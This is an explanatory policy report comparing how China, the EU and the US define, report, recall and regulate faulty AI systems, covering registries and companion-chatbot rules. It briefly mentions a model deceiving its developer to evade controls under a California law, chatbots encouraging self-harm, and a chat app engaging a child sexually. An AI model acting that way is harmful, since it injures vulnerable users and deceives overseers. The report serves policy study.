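# How China, the European Union and the United States handle incidents and recalls of faulty AI systems

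## What counts as an AI incident and what does it mean to recall an AI system?

In December 2025 Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled the driving software of 3,067 vehicles because it sometimes drove them past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Every affected vehicle had already received new software by 17 November, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

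Handling an AI incident means noticing that a deployed system has caused or could cause harm, telling someone with the power to act, finding the cause, and then correcting, restricting or removing the system. China, the European Union and the United States all do some of this. They rely mostly on older laws about cars, medical devices, consumer protection and personal data, and less on laws written for AI. The terms come from all of these laws, so the same word can have different meanings, and "recall" causes the most confusion.

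### Incidents, serious incidents and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. This is a shortened version of the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the harms that count: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes financial loss. The harm may be indirect, result from deliberate misuse, or occur before the system is released, as when a developer infringes copyright while training a model.

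A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as AI hazards, a separate category that also includes any other circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives legal force to the term "serious incident". It defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. (The wording follows Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's text of the Act as amended in July 2026.) Read literally, "irreversible" would exclude a system that blacked out a city for a day, unless the blackout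 also killed someone or did serious damage. The clause on fundamental rights doesn't specify that an infringement must be serious, so any infringement appears to qualify, whereas the OECD's matching category covers only serious violations.

The AI Act's definition excludes near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that others include them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, accepts any alleged "harm or near harm event". California's 2025 law on the most capable models makes an event reportable before anyone is harmed in one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

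The school-bus case is classified differently under each of these definitions. No Waymo vehicle hit anyone, so for the OECD the case is most naturally a hazard, while for the AI Incident Database a near harm is enough to count as an incident. The case would not meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, and most of the Act does not apply to cars, which have their own EU rules. Under American vehicle law, a recall depends on whether the product has a safety defect, so one could follow without any injury. A country's lists of AI incidents and AI recalls may therefore overlap little.

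### Correction, withdrawal and recall

A corrective action is any step that removes a fault or its risk, from a software patch to taking the system out of use. The AI Act distinguishes two of the stronger actions, withdrawal and recall, by whether the system is already in use. Withdrawal stops a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, but doesn't affect copies already in use. Recall applies to those copies and covers any measure that aims to return the system to its provider (the organisation that develops it or markets it under its own name), take it out of service, or disable its use by deployers (the organisations that use it in their own work).

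Recalls can work for software because they include disabling a system as well as returning it to its provider. Cancelling a customer's access to a chatbot, shutting down a server or sending an update that locks a feature would each count as a recall under the Act.

A patch that leaves the system running is harder to classify. On a literal reading of the AI Act, it is a corrective action short of recall, because the system is neither returned nor disabled. In US vehicle law, a "recall" is the whole formal process in which a manufacturer declares a safety defect and remedies it, and a patch is an ordinary remedy. Chinese practice is similar. When the electronics company Xiaomi recalled 116,887 electric cars in September 2025 over a weakness in their highway driving assistance, the remedy was a remote software update, according to OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs*. Because definitions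 differ, one regulator may record a hundred recalls and another none, even if both oversaw the same number of repairs.

This is also why a recall can be finished before it is announced. With a faulty brake hose, the announcement has to come first because owners must bring their cars to a garage. A company that controls the software remotely can install a repair as soon as its engineers have tested it, and make the legal declaration later. Waymo began updating its vehicles on 5 November 2025 and decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, which NHTSA announced on 11 December (Claims Journal, 2025). The gap was longer in an earlier case involving collisions with barriers. Waymo finished that update in December 2024 and decided on the recall on 1 May 2025 "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

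Repairing a defect quickly is safer than repairing it slowly, but a recall of this kind is mainly a public record of the defect and the remedy. An authority that relied only on recall notices would learn of each repair after it was made.

### From detection to learning

Incident handling has seven stages: detection, reporting, triage, investigation, correction, checking that the correction worked, and learning. They often overlap, and a company may well correct a fault before reporting it.

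Detection starts with the provider's own monitoring. For chatbots and similar systems, Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of the logs for failures that both missed. This monitoring is necessary but misses many failures. They cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. When harm happens far from the provider's servers, or is spread thinly over many people, it may be detected only if someone who suffered it complains.

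Reporting means telling the maker or an authority about a possible incident. Triage then separates false alarms from real incidents and ranks the real ones by severity, so that urgent cases reach the right people first. There is no standard severity scale for AI incidents, so two companies can rank the same event differently.

Investigators look for the cause of an incident, and they can only use evidence that somebody kept. They need a technical record of what users asked, what the system did and which permissions it had, and an organisational record of who changed the design after release and who approved the change. In the European Commission's draft reporting templates, the initial report covers only a likely cause, and the final report covers the root cause. That seems sensible, because people know little about an incident in the first days.

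Checking whether a correction worked gets less attention than the correction itself, and less than it should. The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more school-bus incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district was in effect using its own records to check the update.

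Learning means using one failure to prevent the next, including at other companies. A near miss can reveal the same fault as an accident without the casualties, and older high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses to learn from them. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### How far the state is involved, and which authorities act

In a state-coordinated deployment regime, public authorities set or supervise the conditions for releasing an AI system and can order changes after release. The extent of this control can vary.

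The strictest arrangement requires an authority to approve a product before anyone may sell it, as with higher-risk medical devices in the United States and new car models in China and the EU. Registration is less strict and requires the company only to file a record with the authority, as certain online services in China do through an algorithm filing, though filing resembles approval wherever officials can refuse to accept it. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the authority checks later. The United States regulates cars this way, and the EU will do the same for many of the systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, whose main requirements start to apply in December 2027. Liability after harm is the loosest arrangement and barely fits the definition. The company releases what it likes, and a court or agency may later make it pay or change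 course.

An authority that is involved early has records to consult when something fails. This helps less with software, because the version the authority examined may not be the version that failed.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, keeps the algorithm filings and can issue rectification orders, which require a company to correct a fault or violation by a deadline. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees product quality and supervises vehicle recalls. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) decides which car models may go on sale.

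In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and can order companies to correct, withdraw or recall them.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including those that contain AI, and monitors them for problems after sale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes action against unfair or deceptive business practices but has no general power to approve AI products in advance.

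The AI Office is the only one of these bodies set up specifically for AI. The others deal with AI through their work on cars, scanners, websites or advertising.

### Why a count of press reports is not a rate of harm

Much of what companies tell authorities is not made public. The AI Act, for instance, does not require anyone to pool or publish serious-incident reports (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). The public record of AI failures therefore comes largely from press reports collected in a few databases.

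The largest is the OECD's monitor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it works. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by the event they cover. Language models then classify about 1,000 AI-related events a day as incidents, hazards or unrelated news. They first label each event from a summary, then label its articles one by one, and the most common label among the articles decides the classification. Another model merges similar events. The OECD does not verify the facts, and an article published more than four days after an event will probably become a separate entry.

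By early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 entries. The AI Incident Database, where people submit reports and human editors decide what to include, had reached incident number 1,618 at the end of July. The two draw on much of the same press, so the gap of more than ten to one mostly reflects differences in method rather than in the amount of harm.

The monitor's newest entries show some of what the larger number includes. On 4 December it had two entries on the same fall in the price of bitcoin. It lists an investor's warning about human extinction as a hazard. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an elderly man from sending money to a romance scammer. The monitor labels this an incident, although the OECD defines a near miss as a hazard. It labelled most articles about Xiaomi's recall as incidents, some because of a fatal crash and others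 only because of the risk, but it labelled at least one as a hazard.

Human editing also distorts incident databases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, including a conspicuous cluster from Kosovo. The cluster appeared because Atherton had gone back through local news while following up stories about election deepfakes. This search found cases that foreign media had ignored, but the cluster does not show that Kosovo has an unusual number of AI incidents.

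Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology to say what is wrong with such counts. A count mixes three quantities, which one can write roughly as a product:

*recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the record*

If the count doubles, any one of the three may have doubled. The last term also varies greatly by type of harm. A robotaxi crash in an American city will almost certainly reach the databases, but they will probably never include a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people write in English.

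They tried to separate the terms for American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of them. For 2025 they estimated 12 million conversations, 4 million of them with bad responses. The number of bad responses rose by about two thirds, while their share fell from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general trend stories, only one individual case was left for 2024 and three for 2025.

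These estimates are uncertain. They apply OpenAI's figures for its own products to all other chatbots, and OpenAI measured its bad responses on especially challenging conversations, so 60 per cent is probably too high for ordinary ones. In the researchers' own simulation, the probability that use grew while harm per use fell was only 58.6 per cent. Still, accounting for even a rough estimate of use leads to a different conclusion from the press count alone.

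The databases are still useful for showing that a type of failure has happened, preserving details that help investigators elsewhere, and setting a minimum for the true number of incidents. They also track media attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the monitor this way, following 14 themes as their share of coverage rises or falls. According to the monitor's front page, incidents are getting more coverage but make up a shrinking share of all AI news. That share measures news coverage. Calculating a rate of harm would require figures such as miles driven, patients scanned or conversations held, which nobody outside the company has for most AI systems.

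## What do algorithm registries record, and do they help when a system fails?

An algorithm registry is an official list of automated systems. Companies or public bodies add their systems whether or not anything has gone wrong, so investigators could use a registry to find a system's name, the organisation responsible for it and the other products that depend on it, which they cannot get from a collection of press reports. China has kept a registry since 2022, which is long enough to see how much of this information one provides in practice.

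### How a company files a recommendation algorithm in China

China's first filing rules took effect in March 2022. They cover algorithms that choose what people see or do online, for instance by ranking search results, recommending videos or assigning deliveries to couriers. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) provides an English text.

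A company must file with the registry if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". An older regulation applies these terms to forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, live streams and similar services. *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, by the lawyers Wang and Yang, advises companies to read them broadly, because they may cover almost any service that gives information to the public. Qian's *China’s AI Landscape* says the registry excludes AI that a company uses only internally.

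Filing has four steps:

1. Within ten working days of launching the service, the company sends the CAC its name, the form of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish.
2. The national or provincial office has 30 working days to check that the papers are complete. If they are, it accepts the filing, issues a number and publishes the entry. If not, it refuses and explains why.
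3. The company displays the number on its website or app, with a link to the entry.
4. The company updates the entry within ten working days of any change to the filed information, and cancels it within 20 working days of ending the service.

Because the first deadline runs from launch, a service can operate for 40 working days, or about eight weeks, before its entry appears. Officials can refuse an incomplete filing, but the rules don't let them refuse one because the algorithm looks dangerous. They can instead use a separate power to assess an algorithm's security and set a deadline for fixing any problems.

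The Guangzhou industry bureau's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists the four documents a company needs to file an algorithm: a pledge, an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment, and the text for publication, which is the only one the public sees.

### What an investigator could learn from Weibo's filing

The published text is short. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the first filings that the CAC released and found that each usually consisted of a single page with six brief answers. One filing covered the "hot search" list of trending topics on Weibo, a Chinese social network. It described the ranking in roughly these terms:

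*hot-search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient*

If a false rumour that a bank is failing reached the top of the list and set off a run on the bank, an investigator would want to know which version of the algorithm was running that day, who saw the rumour and why it ranked so high. The formula points to some possible causes, such as fake accounts inflating the discussion count, but it does not show how Weibo measures each kind of popularity or whether staff can move a topic by hand. Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could more or less have guessed the description.

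The CAC collects more information than it publishes. Sheehan and Du worked out from screenshots in the registry's user manual that companies must name each training data set and its source, declare whether the algorithm processes biometric or other personal data, and upload a security self-assessment. The manual does not show what the self-assessment must cover. Companies do not appear to hand over the algorithm or its code.

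The table shows whether each part of such a filing would help to identify the faulty version, the people affected and the cause.

| Part of the filing | Who sees it | Faulty version | People affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, algorithm name and filing number | Public | No | No | No, but shows whom to ask |
| Basic principle and operating mechanism | Public | No | No | Suggests which inputs to check |
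| Names and sources of training data | CAC | Only if the data changed between versions | No | Perhaps, if the data were faulty |
| Use of biometric or other personal data | CAC | No | No | Perhaps, in a privacy case |
| Security self-assessment | CAC | Only if it names a version | No | Perhaps, if the company foresaw the fault |

The company's name and filing number are the most dependably useful parts of a registry entry. Officials can use them to identify the company, which the rules require to keep network records and give officials technical support. This helps most with an obscure app whose owner is hard to find, since officials already know who runs a well-known service like Weibo.

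The biggest gap is that entries don't identify the software version. A company has to update its entry when the filed information changes, but a description this vague can stay accurate through many changes to the software. For example, if Weibo changed how it measures search popularity, the published formula would still be correct.

Officials may also struggle to use the information they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology to the CAC. Sheehan and Du still think the registry was worth building. Before it existed, officials did not know what information they lacked, and even a rough list of influential algorithms helps them see where to ask for more.

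### The stricter filing for generative AI

In late 2022 China extended the same filing requirement to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. It also covers companies that supply the technology to others. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once as the provider of a consumer app and website, and again as a supplier to businesses, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The CAC publishes these filings in batches. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* runs to a nineteenth batch, on 30 October 2026.

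China's 2023 rules for generative AI services repeat the earlier duties, a security assessment and a filing, but in practice officials created a second, much harder procedure, according to lawyers who guide companies through it and spoke to Bit Wise in 2024. A company with a public chatbot typically completes the ordinary filing first. It then gives the provincial CAC office test accounts, and officials or their contractors question the model before launch. If the answers do not satisfy them, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. Bit Wise's sources agreed that the tests focus on content security, mainly whether the model produces material that the authorities forbid. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still describe a "dual filing" requirement.

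The company also submits its self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. An investigator could learn much more from these documents than from Weibo's six answers. If a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous medical advice, the investigator could see from the test questions whether the company had checked for that kind of failure.

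Companies that build an app on somebody else's filed model have an easier route and only register with the local CAC office. Under the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on recent filings, every generative AI app already online should display the name and number of the filed or registered model it uses. This is probably the most useful part of the system for incident response, because anyone who gets a harmful answer from an app can trace it to the underlying model. Local offices could also find the apps that depend on a faulty model, provided their records list the model behind each app.

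In China, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had registered locally by 31 October 2026. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

These totals do not show how many models are in use. Qian analysed more than 6,000 generative AI and deep-synthesis records, up to November 2025, and found that they are organised by model family. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which were separate releases, share one entry, and most updates never appear. Some local governments also pay companies to file. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, so subsidies may explain part of the growth in records.

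On 9 November 2026 the CAC moved generative AI, ordinary algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services into one filing system and closed the old algorithm website (*关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告*, 2026). The public can search the new system by company, filing name or filing number (ITHome, *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线*, 2026), which suits someone who already knows which system failed.

### Registration as a licence

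Experts disagree about whether the generative AI filing is a formality or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, reports that lawyers have seen many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, also quoted there, argues that officials turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Evidence from practice favours Sheehan's view. Bit Wise concludes that regulators can keep a model offline, and Qian finds that newly developed models usually wait two to five months, longer than the 30 working days in the original rules.

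A licence requirement lets officials act quickly, because they can remove an unregistered chatbot by showing only that it has no registration number. Proving that it injured someone could take months. Private companies can also check for permits, without having to show that an app has done any harm. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. It said the apps lacked the permits they needed in China, including one from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (quoted in Xie and Zhao, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*).

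This power is greatest before launch, when the company still needs something from the regulator. Afterwards, the 2022 rules allow officials to cancel a filing on only a few grounds: the company obtained it by deception, ended the service without cancelling it, or received a penalty such as the closure of its website or the loss of its business licence. Harm caused by the algorithm is not a ground in itself. Except in cases of deception, cancellation mostly removes the entry for a service that has already stopped. Officials may rely more on informal pressure, since Bit Wise found signs that the CAC stays in contact with providers after launch.

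Chinese legal writers also criticize the filing system. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that the legal status of a filing is disputed, that the required contents are unclear and that there is no proper mechanism for disclosing them. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a law article on generative AI filings, finds that the authorities do not fully perform their own filing duties, and calls for a system for sharing the records between agencies. A product regulator investigating an accident can use a self-assessment in the CAC's files only if the CAC passes it on.

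### Looking for filings that changed after harm

If the registry sped up incident response, its records should show officials refusing, changing or cancelling filings after a system hurt someone. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists 133 new generative AI filings, one changed filing and no cancellations. It does not name the changed service or give the reason for the change.

One filing change known from the press was unrelated to harm. Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), published in July, listed Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on Apple's devices, among seven on-phone services. By 9 November its filing also covered tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Sheehan and Du, Bit Wise and Qian all studied the registry closely, and none describes officials refusing, changing or cancelling a filing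 because of an injury or another concrete harm.

There may be cases that have not been made public, because the CAC announces only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. A cancellation would not lower the running total, which counts every filing ever completed.

Officials also act against AI products in other ways. They dealt with more than 14,000 in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is more than six times the number of generative AI services and apps on the CAC's lists combined, so most of these products probably had no entry there to change.

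A more basic problem is that a filing describes what a company meant to build and which risks it foresaw, while the evidence of what the system did is in the company's logs. An entry would be much more useful after a failure if it also listed each version's release date, the changes since the previous version, and the products that rely on the model.

### Registries in the EU and the United States

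The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, with somewhat better information about who uses them. Under Article 49, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, a provider must register a system before marketing it for most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring. A provider that decides its system for a listed use is not high-risk must still register it, which helps authorities find doubtful exemptions. Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system. If software for assessing benefit claims failed in one city, an investigator could look up which other public bodies use it. Private employers and banks have no such duty, so an investigator could not use the database to find most of the companies using a faulty hiring tool.

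The Act's annex on registration requires each entry to give the system's status, including whether the provider has recalled it. The database could therefore be used to publish corrections as well as launches. But entries for policing, migration and border control are in a closed section, accessible only to the Commission and certain national authorities, and systems for critical infrastructure are listed in national registers.

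In the EU too, a high-risk system can behave differently from the version its provider first assessed without any new assessment. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count. No incident has yet tested the EU database, because the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems.

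The Netherlands has a public register of algorithms that government bodies use. It does not cover private companies. Entries describe in ordinary language what an algorithm is for, what role staff play in its decisions and whom to contact. The register is most useful to someone who has received a wrong decision and wants to know whether software was involved.

US federal agencies publish inventories of their own AI uses. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in 2025, also sets minimum practices for their "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. If the system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

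This rule ties a registry to a decision about whether a system may keep running, a link that is looser in the Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms. The inventories are weak evidence that agencies obey the rule. They mark some uses as retired, but an agency may retire software because a contract ended or a better tool arrived. An entry would document a termination under the rule only if it named the practice the system failed to meet and said when the agency stopped using the system.

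## How does China act when an online algorithm or chatbot causes harm?

Chinese officials have few grounds for cancelling a filing after a service has caused harm, so they mostly act on the service. They can summon the company, order it to fix the problem, or restrict or shut down the service. The CAC and its provincial offices lead this work, while the industry ministry, the police and other departments have powers of their own.

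### From a summons to closure

The CAC's companion rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, set out most of the sequence of responses to harm in one place. They cover chatbots and similar services that imitate a person and offer the public ongoing emotional interaction. Older laws on other online services contain many of the same measures.

| Measure | What it involves | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
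| Summons | Officials call in the head of the company and tell it what to put right | Article 29 of the companion rules; the Cybersecurity Law |
| Warning and rectification order | The company must correct the violation by a deadline, and officials may criticise it publicly | Article 30 of the companion rules; the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms; the 2023 measures on generative AI |
| Suspension | The company stops registering new users or pauses a related service | Article 30 of the companion rules |
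| Removal from app stores | The store refuses, labels, suspends or removes an app that breaks national rules | Article 25 of the companion rules |
| Order to stop the service, with or without a fine | The company stops providing the service | Article 30 of the companion rules, if it refuses to correct the violation or the case is serious |
| Closure | The company loses its website or app | The Cybersecurity Law, for serious failures to block prohibited content |

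A summons is the quickest of these measures because officials can issue one over a fairly large safety risk without first proving a violation. The company must then make the changes they ask for. In a serious case, officials can skip the early steps and order the service to stop at once.

Removing an app from an app store prevents new downloads, but copies already on people's phones may keep working. In the EU's terms, this is closer to a withdrawal than a recall. An order to stop the service affects every user if the chatbot runs on the company's own servers, as most do.

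The fines in the companion rules are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangered someone's life or health and caused actual harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $14,000 to $28,000. These amounts apply only where no higher law sets a penalty. For a large company, losing the service or its place in the app stores would cost far more.

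### What Article 14 requires of a chatbot provider

A provider must also act whether or not an official has noticed the problem. Under Article 14 of the 2023 generative AI measures, in the English text published by CYRILLA, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop the system from generating or transmitting it, remove it, correct the fault through measures such as further training of the model, and report the case to the authorities.

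Article 14's duty to correct the model is the most useful of the three, because it makes the provider deal with the cause of a harmful answer as well as the answer itself. If a chatbot gives somebody instructions for making a bomb, deleting the answer doesn't stop it from giving the same instructions to the next person who asks.

China's final measures on generative AI set no deadline for correcting a model that produces illegal content. The April 2023 draft, which AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* provides in English, gave companies three months to retrain a model so that it would not produce the same content again. Dropping this limit was reasonable for faults that nobody yet knows how to train away, but it left officials without a date after which a correction is late. The reporting duty has no deadline or severity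 threshold either. Read literally, it would require a large provider to report every illegal sentence its chatbot produces, which seems unlikely to happen in practice.

The bigger limitation is that the duty applies only to illegal content. Pornography and banned political speech clearly qualify. Incorrect advice about a drug dose may not, even if it kills someone, unless a law prohibits that kind of answer. The duty may also not cover an AI agent that deletes a customer's files, because the agent has not necessarily produced any content.

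### Reporting a network incident within hours

Much stricter deadlines apply to cybersecurity incidents, under measures in force since 1 November 2025. The CAC's questions and answers on the measures include incidents caused by human error, by defects or failures in software and hardware, and by events beyond anyone's control. The incident must harm a network, an information system, or the data and business applications in it, and have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. An AI system that breaks down without being attacked could therefore qualify.

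The measures divide incidents into four levels, and an incident needs to reach only one of a level's thresholds to qualify for it. The main thresholds below come from Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025).

| Level | Outage of critical infrastructure | People whose data are lost | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | Whole system for 6 hours, or main functions for 24 hours | Over 100 million | Over 100 million yuan |
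| Major | Whole system for 1 hour, or main functions for 3 hours | Over 10 million | Over 20 million yuan |
| Relatively major | Whole system for 10 minutes, or main functions for 30 minutes | Over 1 million | Over 5 million yuan |
| Ordinary | Anything less that still poses a definite threat | | |

Companies must report incidents at the top three levels. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to tell the department responsible for its sector and the police. Central government bodies have two hours, and everyone else has four hours to tell the provincial CAC office. For the two highest levels, a sector department must in turn inform the national authorities within half an hour, and a provincial office must do so within an hour.

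A company can't establish the cause of a complicated failure in an hour, so it may first report basic facts such as which system failed, when, with what effects and what it has done so far. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* gives it 24 hours to supply the rest. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the company must send a full review of the causes, the harm, who was responsible and the lessons. Officials may reduce or waive the penalty if the company took reasonable precautions and reported on time. They must impose a heavier penalty if a late or false report led to serious harm.

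Whether an AI failure falls under these measures depends on what it damages. If a faulty AI agent stopped the main functions of a national payment system for 40 minutes, the operator would have to report it within an hour. A chatbot company that leaked the conversations of two million users would have four hours to report the leak. But there is probably nothing to report if a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself, because the servers still work and no data are missing. The same is true of a delivery algorithm that gives couriers too little time to ride safely, or a hiring model that rejects women. A credit model that loses a lender 6 million yuan is a borderline case, because the loss is large enough but it isn't clear that a bad decision counts as harm to a business application.

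An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law did little to close this gap. It passed on 28 October 2025, according to JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), and took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious breaches, such as one that disables the main functions of critical infrastructure. It also added an article on AI, under which the state will support research and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but that article does not require companies to report injuries caused by AI systems.

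### When a companion chatbot finds a user in danger

The companion rules cover the kind of harm that the cybersecurity measures miss. Under Article 13, a provider that notices a user in extreme distress must promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The provider must collect those contact details at sign-up.

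According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the December 2025 draft required the company to pass suicide and self-harm cases to a human employee. Geopolitechs expected companies to find the draft's provisions extremely difficult to put into practice. The final Article 13 does not mention handing cases to a human, so a company could perhaps comply with an automated response and an automated message to the user's mother.

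Nor do the companion rules require the company to report an individual case to the CAC. If it discovers a major safety risk, Article 24 tells it to restrict functions or stop the service and to keep records, but again not to report. Officials learn about such cases mainly through safety assessments. A company must send one to the provincial office when:

- it launches a companion service or adds related functions;
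- new technology changes the service significantly;
- the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users;
- a safety risk could affect national security or the public interest.

Each assessment must cover how the company identifies and handles users in extreme situations, how it deals with complaints, and whether it has fixed the major problems that it or officials found. The provincial office reviews these documents every year and can inspect the company on site. This process should reveal a service that handles crises badly over many months, but it is less suited to catching a dangerous update, which could hurt people long before the next assessment.

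Large companies reacted before officials had enforced anything. Tencent's Yuanbao withdrew its function for user-made AI characters on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen announced that theirs would close on 15 July (Song and Wen, 2026, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长” 专家详解大厂“急刹车”后还有哪些难题*). Beijing News reporter Cheng (2026) checked both apps that day for *告别“赛博恋人”？新规为AI情感陪伴戴紧箍，豆包、千问切割*. In the afternoon, people could still use Doubao's recommended characters but could not create new ones, and by evening the whole section was gone.

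Smaller services stayed open and changed their products. In August, *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (Zhong, 2026) found that two companion apps, EVE and MoMood, required adults to register with their real name, identity number and an emergency contact. Some platforms blocked minors from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

### What officials did in three cases

In June 2025 a Chinese news site reported that an AI chat app had drawn a ten-year-old girl into sexual conversations and into cutting her wrist. Song and Wen, who recount the case, add that the app's character kept sending explicit messages after being told that the user was ten. That month the Shanghai CAC office summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, one of the AI chat apps the press had criticised, and told it to correct vulgar content that was harming minors. Officials acted soon after reports of harm to a child, which is close to what one would hope for. National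 rules for such services followed thirteen months later.

On 20 September 2025 the CAC announced action against Weibo over the recommendation algorithm behind its hot-search list, which has one of the vague filings described earlier. The case involved no injury, but trivia about celebrities kept appearing near the top of the list. The Beijing office summoned Weibo, gave it a warning and a deadline to correct the problem, and called for strict treatment of the people responsible. The CAC did not explain in its brief announcement how the ranking had put the trivia there or what Weibo had to change in it.

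The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which apply to courier dispatch as well, also cover more tangible harms. They forbid companies from charging people unreasonably different prices based on their habits, as the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. Officials publicise such cases less than those about bad content, and neither notice on the large AI campaign of 2026 includes one.

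That campaign began in April 2026. Its first phase targeted unregistered models, weak safety filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. By 6 July officials had dealt with the more than 14,000 AI products mentioned earlier, including websites, apps and agents. They had also removed over 6 million pieces of content, 1,300 AI goods on sale and nine open-source data sets, according to the official notice in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026).

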